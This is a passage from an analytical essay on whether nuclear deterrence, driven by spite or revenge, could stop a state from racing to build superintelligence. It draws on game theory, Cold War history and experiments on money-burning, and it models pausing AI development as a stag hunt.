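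Lewis then argues that the paradox has nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions but not how much of the country was left, or what would best protect it. A counterattack might be useless, or it might destroy the enemy's remaining missiles or stop the war before everything was lost. The president could never know that retaliation would achieve nothing but vengeance. Lewis therefore thinks that intending to retaliate only if it would be right is enough to deter an enemy. Even a strike aimed solely at the enemy's unfired weapons would destroy much else, and any enemy would fear it.

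This seems the best answer for a state under nuclear attack, but it depends on the confusion after the attack. A government that had lost an AI race peacefully would still have its cities, communications and advisers. It would know that it still had a country and that a nuclear war would probably destroy it. It might not know what the rival meant to do with its superintelligence, or whether missiles could still stop the rival. If it thought they could, it would have a reason to fire, but that would be a preventive attack, not retaliation.

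### Threats that leave something to chance

A state cannot solve the problem by announcing that it will fight, because a state that would back down has the same reason to make the announcement (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, 2026). The economist Thomas Schelling saw that a state might do better by giving up some control over what happens. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state starts something dangerous, such as a blockade or a small clash, that could grow into a war neither side wants.

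A small risk of war may be enough to deter a rival. Suppose the rival in the table would still gain 4 by acting, but acting also creates a 5 per cent chance of a war in which it would lose 100. Its expected loss from war is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than the gain.

The victim, too, would lose much less on average by running a risk of war than by starting one. If it runs the 5 per cent risk and then has to submit anyway, it loses 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24 on average, compared with 100 for certain retaliation. But it would lose only 20 by submitting at once. With these numbers, a victim that cares only about itself will therefore run the risk only if there is more than about a 21 per cent chance that the rival will back down and undo what it has done.

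The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard case. President Kennedy would have had trouble convincing anyone that he would deliberately start a nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he could order a naval blockade that might lead to one. On 27 October, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American ships dropped small signalling charges on a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles, in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw missiles from Turkey. Similarly, *Deterrence and Deontology* argues that in virtually every realistic case, a threat of limited nuclear use is credible because it could escalate.

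The main defect of such a threat is that the danger has to be real, and nobody can hold it at 5 per cent. The American sailors were running a risk they did not know about. In an AI race, what the rival has done is also hard to undo. The Soviet Union could put its missiles back on ships, and American aircraft could count them as they left. A state that had finished a superintelligence could offer to delete it, but its rival could hardly be sure that no copy remained. A threat of this kind therefore makes more sense while the rival is still building the system and can stop.

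### Automatic retaliation

The victim could also hand the decision to someone or something else. Kavka mentions people whom everyone knows to be eager to punish the offence, and machines that retaliate automatically. With a machine in charge, the victim has no choice left to make after the attack, so the rival cannot count on the victim to submit.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine, a computer that would set off enough bombs to kill everyone on earth if it detected a nuclear attack on the United States. Kahn did not want anyone to build it. A fault could end human life, and nobody could stop the machine if the attack turned out to be small or accidental.

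The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, was more cautious because it left the final decision to people. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system but decided against it. The leadership would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the military command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Like any other survivors, those officers would have had to decide whether retaliation still served any purpose.

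The Soviet Union also weakened Perimeter as a deterrent by keeping it secret, since a threat cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. The system may have been more useful for calming Soviet leaders, who had less reason to fire at the first alarm if they trusted that someone would retaliate after their deaths. In one false alarm, in September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was wrong. A fully automatic system that relied on those satellites might have started a war.

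Sawada and colleagues propose a milder kind of automation. A government would commit itself, by law or through software, to a rule that ties visible and costly steps, such as putting its forces on alert, to how much it turns out to care about a dispute. It would remain free to decide whether to fight. They also cite evidence that people see automated systems as a commitment. In their model, the rule does not make war more likely than ordinary costly signals do. But it works by revealing how willing a state is to fight, so it cannot help a state that would rather submit.

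### Orders written in advance

Britain's sealed letters allow a submarine commander to retaliate after the government is dead. Each new prime minister writes one by hand for each of the four missile submarines, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The prime minister's options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

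The letters don't solve the credibility problem, because a prime minister who sees no point in retaliating can write an order not to, and nobody outside can check. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said that he would have given the order to fire if he had thought it necessary. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary who would have had to decide if the prime minister had been killed, said that he would not have retaliated. An enemy in the 1960s and 1970s could not have known whether Britain would retaliate. That uncertainty may have been enough to deter a nuclear attack, since even a modest chance of losing Moscow was a very serious risk to take in order to destroy Britain.

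### Reputation

States also carry out threats, even when doing so hurts them, so that others will believe the next one. In March 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, listed American aims in Vietnam and gave 70 per cent of the weight to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would harm the country's reputation as a guarantor. A government that thinks this way may fight over something that is not worth a war in itself.

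A leader can raise the stakes further by making a threat in public, so that backing down would be embarrassing. Sawada and colleagues find some support for this in earlier research but thinner evidence that the embarrassment is usually enough to commit a state to fight. Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line" in 2012. After a large chemical attack the following year, he accepted a deal to remove the weapons instead of striking. When the embarrassment is large enough to bind a leader, it could push the country into a war it would have done better to avoid.

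A reputation for toughness is also useful only if there are later disputes. Selten showed why with the example of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of several towns. The chain would like to start a price war in the first town to scare off the other competitors. But in the last town it has nobody left to scare, so it will not fight. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would scare nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. In practice, a little doubt about whether the chain enjoys fighting can keep competitors away for a long time. Such doubt helps a state less if it expects permanent domination, because it is in the same position as the chain in the last town. It expects no later dispute in which a reputation for toughness could make up for the damage of a nuclear war.

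### Seeming irrational

If no sane leader would carry out the threat to retaliate, a leader might make it more credible by seeming mad. Richard Nixon reportedly told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war, and called this his "madman theory". In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert and sent armed bombers towards the Soviet Union, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make concessions. Moscow did not, and Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, who reconstructed the episode in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), found no sign that the alert had helped.

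Roseanne McManus, in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), measured which leaders had a reputation for madness and compared how they fared in international disputes. The reputation made them worse at deterring challenges in general. In crises it sometimes hurt them too, although it could help under certain conditions.

To work, a threat probably has to come with a believable promise not to attack if the rival complies, because a rival that may be attacked anyway has little reason to hold back. In an AI race, it might instead decide that it needs superintelligence sooner, to protect itself from an irrational leader with nuclear weapons.

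### A rival that wins without firing a shot

States have designed their retaliation systems to respond to attacks. The Soviet Perimeter system depended on signs of nuclear explosions. A British submarine commander reportedly checks whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting before opening the prime minister's letter. On the day a foreign laboratory finished a superintelligence, there would be no nuclear explosions to detect, and Radio 4 would still be on the air.

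Declared nuclear policies also don't cover a rival that becomes much richer and better armed without attacking anyone. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States said in 2018 that it might use them after a severe non-nuclear attack, including one on its infrastructure or nuclear command system. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use against conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty. A country that used superintelligence to shut down a rival's power grid or disable its missiles might well provoke a nuclear response under the American or Russian policy.

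Kenny suggests that retaliating after devastation may not be quite as mad as attacking first and inviting annihilation. That thought helps make a second strike credible. But the loser of a peaceful race would not have been devastated. If it used nuclear weapons, it would be attacking first and inviting the destruction of a country that was still intact.

A government could announce a rule, for example that it would treat a rival's superintelligence as an act of war. It would then have to define superintelligence and explain how it would detect it. If the rule was precise, the rival could stop just short of the line or cross it secretly. If it was vague, the rival could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a nuclear war. Enforcing the rule automatically would be reckless, since a misleading test result or a faulty spy report could start the war.

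The winner could also make it easier for the loser to submit by offering good terms, such as a share of the new wealth and a promise to leave the loser's government alone. In the table, submitting leaves the loser 20 worse off, but with such terms it might expect to be only 5 worse off. Running a 5 per cent risk of a war that would leave it 100 worse off would then be no better than submitting, even if the winner were certain to back down whenever war did not break out. But the commitment problem would remain, because the loser might doubt that the winner would keep its promises for long.

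## Spite and revenge as a source of deterrence

A state that cares only about itself has little reason to start a nuclear war once it has lost an AI race. But if spite or a desire for revenge makes its leaders want the winner to suffer, they may retaliate even though this makes their own country worse off. A rival that expects retaliation has a reason to hold back. However, spite can also lead a state to attack a rival that has done nothing to it.

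### Four reasons to hurt a rival

Spite is a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm another, whatever the other has done. Revenge is the same willingness in response to a wrong the other has done. A state may also punish a rival to teach it, or anyone watching, not to repeat an offence. Or it may want to weaken a rival because it is worried about relative power, as in most preventive wars. In these last two cases the state hopes to benefit later, while a spiteful or vengeful state wants the harm for its own sake.

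Governments often have several of these motives at once. One way to separate them is to ask whether a state would still hurt its rival under different circumstances.

| Motive | If the rival had done no wrong | If nobody could learn from it | If the rival's strength could never matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Punishment meant to teach | No | No | Yes |
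| Concern with relative power | Yes | Yes | No |

Some cases are still hard to classify. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 as an American-led coalition was driving them out. Smoke might have hidden troops from aircraft, and a ruined Kuwait would have been a weaker rival in the oil market. Iraq had also accused Kuwait of stealing its oil, so the fires may have been revenge, or just spite. To decide, we would need to know whether Saddam Hussein would have given the same order with no grievance and nothing to gain.

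Concern with relative power can also turn into something close to spite. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) describes how an adviser in 1961 urged General Thomas Power, the head of America's Strategic Air Command, to show restraint in nuclear targeting. Power replied that America would have won if the war left only "two Americans and one Russian" alive. A country with more survivors might dominate the world after a war, but with three people left there would be nothing to dominate, so the remark makes sense only if beating the Russians mattered in itself.

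During the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear attack on the United States if it invaded Cuba. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, give Castro as an example of a leader ready for national suicide. But he proposed the attack only as a response to an invasion, so it looks more like revenge than spite, and he called it legitimate defence.

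A state that loses an AI race peacefully is another hard case. If its rival had promised to hold back but secretly pressed on, hurting the winner would be revenge for being cheated. If the rival won openly and broke no promise, hurting it would be spite, unless the loser thought winning was itself a wrong.

### When a loser would retaliate

A simple formula can represent spite. A spiteful state values an outcome at

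its own payoff − *a* × its rival's payoff,

where *a* measures how spiteful it is. A state with *a* = 0 cares only about itself, and a state with *a* = 1 cares only about how far ahead of its rival it is. Karev (2024) uses the same formula in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* and credits it to the researchers Morgan and Steiglitz, who called *a* the "degree of spite".

Suppose retaliation would cost the loser of a race *k* and the winner *L*. By retaliating, the loser gives up *k* and gets satisfaction worth *aL*. It therefore retaliates when

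*aL* > *k*.

If *L* = 100 and *k* = 30, the victim will retaliate only if *a* is more than 0.3. In the earlier example of an empty threat, submitting left the victim 20 worse off and retaliating left it 100 worse off, so *k* was 80. Retaliation took the rival from a gain of 4 to a loss of 100, so *L* was 104. The victim would have carried out its threat if *a* had been above about 0.77.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton used "spite" more narrowly, to mean a willingness to harm oneself to harm another more. A state whose *a* is 1 or less always fits his definition when it retaliates, because *aL* can exceed *k* only if *L* does too. A state with a higher *a* would accept more damage than it inflicted.

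The spite needed for deterrence depends heavily on how the winner treats the loser. If the winner leaves the loser almost nothing, *k* is close to zero and almost any spite is enough. With *k* = 2, for example, *a* only has to exceed 0.02. If the winner offers good terms, the loser has more to lose by fighting, so *a* has to exceed 0.8 when *k* = 80. Good terms may also reduce the loser's wish to hurt the winner.

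Generosity after a victory is therefore a sensible precaution for the winner, but it weakens deterrence, because a rival that plans to be generous has less retaliation to fear than one that plans to be cruel, and so less reason to hold back. The loser also has to believe the offer, since terms that it expects the winner to withdraw in a year add little to *k*.

Spite cannot make up for weapons that the winner's defences would stop. If those defences would prevent nine-tenths of the damage, *L* falls from 100 to 10. The loser might still suffer the same *k* of 30, because the winner would hit back, and in that case the loser would retaliate only if *a* was above 3.

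### Why standing spite makes war more likely

A spiteful state wants its rival to suffer before the race ends as well as after. Suppose a state with *a* = 0.5 could launch an unprovoked attack in which it would lose 40 and its rival would lose 100. A state that cared only about itself would value the attack at −40 and would not launch it. The spiteful state values it at −40 + 0.5 × 100 = +10, so it attacks.

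With these numbers, a state with *a* between 0.3 and 0.4 would retaliate after losing but would not attack unprovoked. That range is too narrow for any government to set its own level of spite within it. The range widens when the attacker would suffer heavy losses, as it would against a country with many nuclear weapons that would survive the strike. If an unprovoked attack meant losing 100 instead of 40, a state would attack only if its *a* was above 1. Mutual assured destruction can therefore restrain a moderately spiteful state. It is less effective against a state that expects to lose the race and most of what it has, because that state has less to lose by attacking.

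Spite also gives a state a reason to attack that is unrelated to its safety. If superintelligence would make its rival better off by 40, a state with *a* = 0.5 counts this as a loss of 20, even if the rival would never harm it. That loss adds to the benefit of stopping the rival's project. The rival could not remove the loss by promising to leave the spiteful state alone, but it might do so by sharing the gains.

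Spite also makes bargains harder to reach. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. Without spite, each prefers any share above $30 to a fight. If both have *a* = 0.5, each needs at least about $43, because every dollar the other player gets makes them worse off. If both have *a* = 1, only an exactly equal split avoids a fight.

Revenge, unlike spite, depends on having been wronged. Suppose a state has *a* = 0 until its rival wrongs it and *a* = 0.5 afterwards. Before the wrong, an attack is worth −40 to the state, so it does not attack. After it, retaliation is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = +20, so it retaliates. A rival that knows this has a reason not to wrong the state, and no reason to fear an attack as long as it doesn't.

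Field argues that nuclear deterrence requires each side to refrain from striking first and to be willing to retaliate. He thinks rational players who cared only about themselves would do neither. They would strike first because their victim would see no point in striking back. Standing spite makes a player willing to retaliate but also weakens its restraint about striking first. Field probably exaggerates how eager selfish players would be to attack. A first strike may do the attacker more harm than good even if nobody retaliates, and, as Lewis pointed out, retaliation may still protect what is left of the victim's country.

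### What counts as a wrong

The threat of revenge prevents war only if both sides roughly agree on what counts as a wrong. McDermott and colleagues argue that people seek revenge not only for injuries but also for benefits, including status, that they think someone has unfairly withheld. They suggest that many attacks that look preemptive are really revenge of this kind. Their examples include Germany's resentment of its treatment after the First World War and Japan's frustration at not getting the deference it thought it deserved. Both countries also wanted territory and resources, so resentment was at most part of the explanation.

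If they are right, revenge can cause a first strike. A Chinese government might regard American controls on chips as a deliberate humiliation, and an American government might feel robbed by Chinese companies that trained their models on American ones. Either could attack in the belief that it was answering a wrong, while the other side saw the attack as unprovoked.

Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack as a wrong, but far fewer people would see building advanced AI first that way. An agreement to hold back on AI development would strengthen deterrence based on revenge, because breaking it would be a wrong that both sides had defined in advance.

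### Telling spite from revenge

A state gains by letting its rival know that it would take revenge, but it loses if the rival mistakes it for a spiteful state that may attack whatever the rival does. Vengeful and spiteful states are hard to tell apart after they have been wronged, because both would retaliate. Their behavior is more informative when they have not been wronged and could do harm with little effort or risk. If a state then repeatedly damages its rival's hospitals or power stations for no gain, it is probably spiteful.

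McDermott and colleagues suggest other ways to tell revenge from what they call negative reciprocity, which is close to punishment meant to teach. Someone punishing this way is angry, does about as much harm as they suffered, and may be satisfied if the offender admits the wrong. A vengeful person hates the offender, often does far more harm than they suffered, and is satisfied only by the offender's suffering. A state that reduces its demands after an apology is therefore less dangerous than one that ignores the apology.

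The speed of a response may also indicate whether the anger behind it is real. McDermott and colleagues think other powers would probably have accepted an Austrian invasion of Serbia immediately after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Austria waited six weeks, and by then its attack looked like a calculated attempt to change the balance of power. But a government can plan an attack in advance and wait for an excuse, so a fast response does not prove that its anger is real.

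A hostile act is often poor evidence of spite because it can have many other causes. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) gives an example from ancient Greece. Sparta could not be sure whether Athens's leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. A junior Athenian commander might have acted more aggressively than those leaders wished, or Athens might have built ships only to preserve the existing balance and assumed that Sparta understood this.

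Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is spiteful. A spiteful rival would carry out a certain kind of cyberattack with probability 0.8, and any other rival would do so with probability 0.2, perhaps for security reasons or by mistake. After such an attack, the chance that the rival is spiteful is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 per cent.

The government should be more worried than before, but the rival is still probably not spiteful. A government that treats the attack as proof of spite may start an avoidable war.

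### False alarms

A vengeful state may also retaliate for an attack that never happened. Suppose that after a real attack, retaliating would do the state 30 units of harm and give it 50 units of satisfaction. If the alarm is false, its cities are still intact, so starting a nuclear war would do it 200 units of harm, and hurting an innocent rival would give it no satisfaction. It should therefore fire only if it is more than about 91 per cent sure that the attack is real. A spiteful state would need to be about 88 per cent sure, because it would get the same 50 units of satisfaction from hurting an innocent rival.

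These numbers are fairly reassuring if leaders can stop to think. But McDermott and colleagues say that revenge deters because people take it automatically, without weighing costs and benefits. If so, the automatic response that makes the threat credible also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Field similarly argues that rigid war plans may deter an enemy better but are riskier when a warning is wrong.

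The destruction of the American warship *Maine* in Havana harbour in 1898 is an example from before nuclear weapons. Nobody found direct evidence that Spain was responsible, but the loss helped push the United States into war with Spain. President McKinley, who had tried to restrain Congress and the public, later said that a peaceful solution might have been possible if people had been less angry.

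### What people do in experiments

Economists have studied spite and revenge by letting people pay to reduce someone else's money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) point out that a player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real players frequently reject unfair ones. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) cite a high-stakes experiment in which players still regularly rejected offers below 30 per cent in the final round.

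Someone who rejects $20 out of $100 in the ultimatum game gives up $20 to cost the other player $80. In the formula, this requires an *a* above 0.25, and rejecting $30 requires an *a* above about 0.43. The game shows that many people will pay to hurt someone, but it doesn't show that they are spiteful. They may be angry about an insulting offer, dislike inequality, or want to teach the other player to be fairer.

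Zizzo and Oswald ran a different experiment with 116 people, most of them students, in groups of four. The players earned money by betting, and two in each group received extra money only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. On average the favoured players had about £11 and the others about £6. Each player could then anonymously destroy other players' money, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound destroyed. Although nobody could gain money this way, 62.5 per cent of players did it, and the average player lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings. The price had little effect on whether people destroyed money.

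Paying 25 pence to destroy a pound suggests an *a* of at least 0.25, but spite was probably not the main reason. The poorer players were much more likely to target money that others had been given than money that others had won by betting, so they seem to have cared whether the others deserved it. Some of the favoured players expected to be targets, and one wrote of destroying other players' money first for that reason.

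In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo tested a variation in which only one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect, so that player was safe from everyone else's. Almost half of the players still destroyed money, eliminating about 23 per cent of the others' earnings. Fear of becoming a victim cannot fully explain this, though resentment of undeserved wealth still might.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove the ordinary reasons for hurting someone. They paid 40 Dutch students to evaluate magazine advertisements and put them in anonymous pairs. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. When the partner could see who was responsible, students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions. When random losses could hide what they had done, they did so in 39.4 per cent.

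Abbink and Sadrieh think many people enjoy being nasty, though they accept that some participants may have been retaliating in advance for harm they expected. Since destroying money was free, the experiment corresponds to *k* = 0, where even slight spite is enough to motivate destruction. It provides little evidence of how much people would pay to hurt someone. The difference between the two conditions suggests that fear of retaliation can restrain nastiness. It also suggests that spite between states may be more dangerous in an untraceable cyberattack than in a missile attack.

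More recent evidence favours revenge over spite. In *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) gave 300 Czech and Slovak students 60 crowns each, a little over two euros, and let them destroy half of a partner's money for free. They also asked each student what they would do if the partner had or had not destroyed money. In another part of the experiment, the partner was richer but could not act, which separated people who wanted to punish from people who disliked inequality.

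Only five students (1.7 per cent) destroyed money every time. Another 45 per cent would destroy it only if their partner did, 6 per cent seemed to be reducing inequality, and 45.3 per cent never destroyed any. Staněk and colleagues did not find more destruction when students could hide it, although their experiment had a 93 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as one reported earlier.

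These results are mixed for deterrence. Standing spite seems to be rare, at least among these students, and the wish for revenge is common, but nearly half of them would not retaliate even when it cost them nothing. The share who retaliate might be much higher after a nuclear attack, because losing a city is far worse than losing about a euro. It might be much lower if retaliation also put the survivors at risk.

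People may attack because they fear spite in others, even when there is little of it. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players earned money over many rounds. Either player could "deactivate" the other, which wiped out their earnings, greatly reduced what they could earn later, and made it impossible for them to strike back. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. Two states in an AI race could be in a similar position if each thought the other would use a decisive advantage cruelly.

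### Revenge and nuclear weapons

McDermott and colleagues use the psychology of revenge to explain why nuclear threats are credible. They argue that our ancestors needed to deter people who might exploit them, and that a person who enjoyed revenge would deter others better than one who first considered whether it was worthwhile. Evolution could therefore have given us a desire for revenge without our being aware of its purpose. They say few people doubt that a country would retaliate after a nuclear attack, because everyone has felt this desire. They even consider automatic systems such as the Soviet Dead Hand psychologically unnecessary.

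On this account, governments can also use revenge to make a weak promise more believable. The United States, for example, has stationed troops in allied countries in numbers too small to stop an invasion. Their deaths would make Americans want to fight, and an invader would know this. A rival that won an AI race without killing anyone would provoke much less anger.

The article presents a theory. The evidence it cites comes from situations far removed from nuclear war and does not show what a president would do after losing several cities. In brain studies, thinking about retaliation activates areas associated with reward, although in some experiments most people felt worse after retaliating. In a study of the Arab–Israeli conflict, making people angry increased their support for compromise, while making them feel hatred reduced it, which supports the distinction between anger and hatred.

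The evidence is better on whether the public would object to killing civilians. In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino described an imaginary war to a representative sample of Americans (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). Iran had attacked an American warship, and the president could either invade, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60 per cent approved of the bomb even if it would kill 2 million civilians. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said support was about the same when it would kill 100,000.

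Revenge seems to have been part of the reason people approved of using nuclear weapons against Iran. Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that people who believed in retribution were much more likely to approve, as were supporters of the death penalty. A large majority of those who approved held ordinary Iranians partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government.

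The survey suggests that public opinion might not stop a leader who wanted to retaliate, but it does not show that people would accept heavy losses for revenge. The bomb in the story was meant to save American soldiers and end the war, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the formula, *k* was negative, because using the bomb left the United States better off than invading. A state that retaliated after losing an AI race, however, would risk the destruction of its own cities.

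### How spite could evolve

Natural selection should usually remove spite, because a spiteful animal harms itself to hurt a victim, while all the victim's other competitors share the benefit without the loss. This can change when few animals are competing. If there are only two, an animal that gives up 1 unit of fitness to make the other lose 3 ends up 2 units ahead. Among 1,000 animals, the same act leaves it 1 unit behind the 998 that weren't involved.

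Karev modelled competition between populations with different values of *a*. Selection favoured no spite in one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the maximum amount in a second, and no particular amount in a third. Whether spite evolves therefore depends on the exact payoffs as well as the type of game.

Patra and colleagues modelled an ultimatum game in which some players were prejudiced and treated others like themselves better. They counted players as spiteful if they offered little and demanded a lot. As prejudice grew stronger, spiteful players remained fairly uncommon until it passed a threshold, then suddenly became dominant. This could mean that people are spiteful towards outsiders more often than the experiments with fellow students suggest.

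Two great powers that mainly compete with each other are more like the two animals than the 1,000. But states do not have offspring that inherit their spite. These models can help explain why people feel spite or want revenge, though we cannot use them to predict how a government will behave.

### From individuals to governments

McDermott and colleagues claim that the people who run states share a desire for revenge, and that institutions affect how they act on it. They also say that states are not like individuals. Leaders may be more sensitive than most people to threats from outsiders, and may have reasons to calm public anger, as McKinley tried to do, or to encourage it.

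Experienced officials may be more cautious than students risking a few euros. In September 1961, Thomas Schelling ran war games at Camp David with senior American strategists, including Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy. Field reports that neither side would use nuclear weapons, however much Schelling provoked them. The players knew that nobody had really attacked their country, so the games are better evidence of reluctance to strike first than of reluctance to retaliate.

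The chain of command can make revenge more or less likely. Suppose three people must all approve or carry out an order to retaliate, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all three do is only about 51 per cent. Now suppose that four submarine commanders can each fire without orders, and each has a 30 per cent chance of wanting revenge enough to fire. The chance that at least one of them fires is about 76 per cent. Delegation can therefore make retaliation likely even when each commander would probably refuse, but it also gives more people a chance to act on a false alarm.

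Military training makes officers less likely to refuse an order to retaliate than one would expect from a survey of their private feelings. They may obey out of duty without wanting revenge, so the feelings of whoever gives the order probably matter most.

That person's *k* may also differ from the country's. A president whose family died in an attack may feel that there is nothing left to lose, even if millions of citizens are still alive. A dictator who expects the winner of an AI race to put him on trial may feel the same even if his country is unharmed. Generous terms for the country would do little to change his mind, so the winner might also have to guarantee his safety.

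## Whether fear of retaliation stops a state from defecting in the AI race

A victim that wants revenge may still fail to deter its rival from defecting in the AI race. The rival may expect to finish undetected, or to disarm the victim before it can respond. It may also hope to gain so much that it accepts the risk of retaliation.

### Why nuclear restraint may not carry over

The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and never fired them at each other. Hunter Ash, in a 2026 post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that AGI does not allow this kind of restraint. A country can build a nuclear weapon and keep it in reserve, but on the view Ash is answering, building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A state that honours an agreement not to build AGI therefore has no AGI to retaliate with when its rival switches one on. Leopold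 Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion in 2024, arguing that any agreement would be very unstable because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to.

Ash's argument overlooks the missiles that a state would still have if it stayed out of the AI race. The state could use them while its rival's system was unfinished, or afterwards if the system had not yet disabled them. But Ash is right that the timing is worse than in ordinary nuclear deterrence. A country with submarines at sea can wait until after a nuclear attack to decide whether to retaliate. If a finished superintelligence could disarm it, the country would have to act sooner, when the danger was still only a forecast, so it would be threatening a preventive attack.

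### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

If states are afraid enough of losing control of AI, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple model of how afraid they must be.

Suppose a state values a safe victory at 1, defeat at −1, loss of control at −9 and an outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence at 0. Whichever state builds it first has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of it, which is equally bad for both sides. If both try to build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows one state's average payoffs.

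| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0 | −2.6 |
| State builds | −1 | −1.8 |

Building alone is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is worse than a mutual pause, so a mutual pause is an equilibrium. Mutual building is also an equilibrium, because a state that stopped alone would lower its payoff from −1.8 to −2.6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone.

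With these values, the game is a stag hunt whenever the chance of losing control is above 10 per cent. If losing control is 99 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Ash wrote that deterrence would fail unless the chance of disaster was "well north of 50%", but in this model the threshold is 50 per cent only if disaster is no worse than victory is good.

How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, but it does affect how much a state must trust its rival before pausing. With a 20 per cent chance of losing control, the state in the table should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause too. That figure would rise to 55 per cent if defeat were twice as bad. It would rise to 81 per cent if defeat kept its original value but the chance of losing control were only 12 per cent, just above the threshold. A government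 that does not trust its rival at all will race in either kind of game.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise calls the race a trust dilemma and concludes that the two sides can cooperate. One reader of the forum essay objected that victory might be worth far more than the model assumes, since a leader might hope that superintelligence would cure ageing. If victory were valuable enough, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again.

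Fear of retaliation can keep a state from defecting when fear of losing control is too weak to do so. If the chance of losing control is 5 per cent, building alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so a state gains by breaking a mutual pause. An expected loss of more than 0.5 from retaliation would make breaking the pause worse than keeping it.

### The condition for deterring defection

The expected loss from retaliation depends on several chances multiplied together. Let *s* be the chance that the victim sees the defection in time, *r* the chance that it can still retaliate, *w* the chance that it is willing to, and *H* the harm it would do. If *G* is what the defector gains compared with holding back, the threat deters it when

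*s* × *r* × *w* × *H* > *G*.

With *s* = 0.6, *r* = 0.9, *w* = 0.3 and *H* = 100, the expected loss is 16.2, which deters a state that would gain 10 by defecting. If the defector hides its project better and *s* falls to 0.3, the expected loss falls to 8.1, so the state defects. Secrecy can therefore defeat deterrence even if the victim's submarines are perfectly safe.

The victim's willingness to retaliate (*w*), whether from spite, revenge or another motive, is only one factor in this product. Doubling *w* to 0.6 would make up for halving *s*, but a government can improve its spying more easily than it can convince a rival that it would start a nuclear war.

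The chances also affect one another. A victim that discovers the project early can retaliate, but its evidence is weak and it may not want to. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think a state would be more likely to risk war if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then, though, the victim may have little time left to retaliate.

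Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the victim discovers the project early, when it is 95 per cent likely to be able to retaliate but 10 per cent likely to be willing, and a 30 per cent chance that it discovers the project late, when both likelihoods are 50 per cent. The chance of retaliation is then 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 10 per cent. If the defector would lose 100 from retaliation, its expected loss is about 10.4, barely enough to deter it from defecting for a gain of 10.

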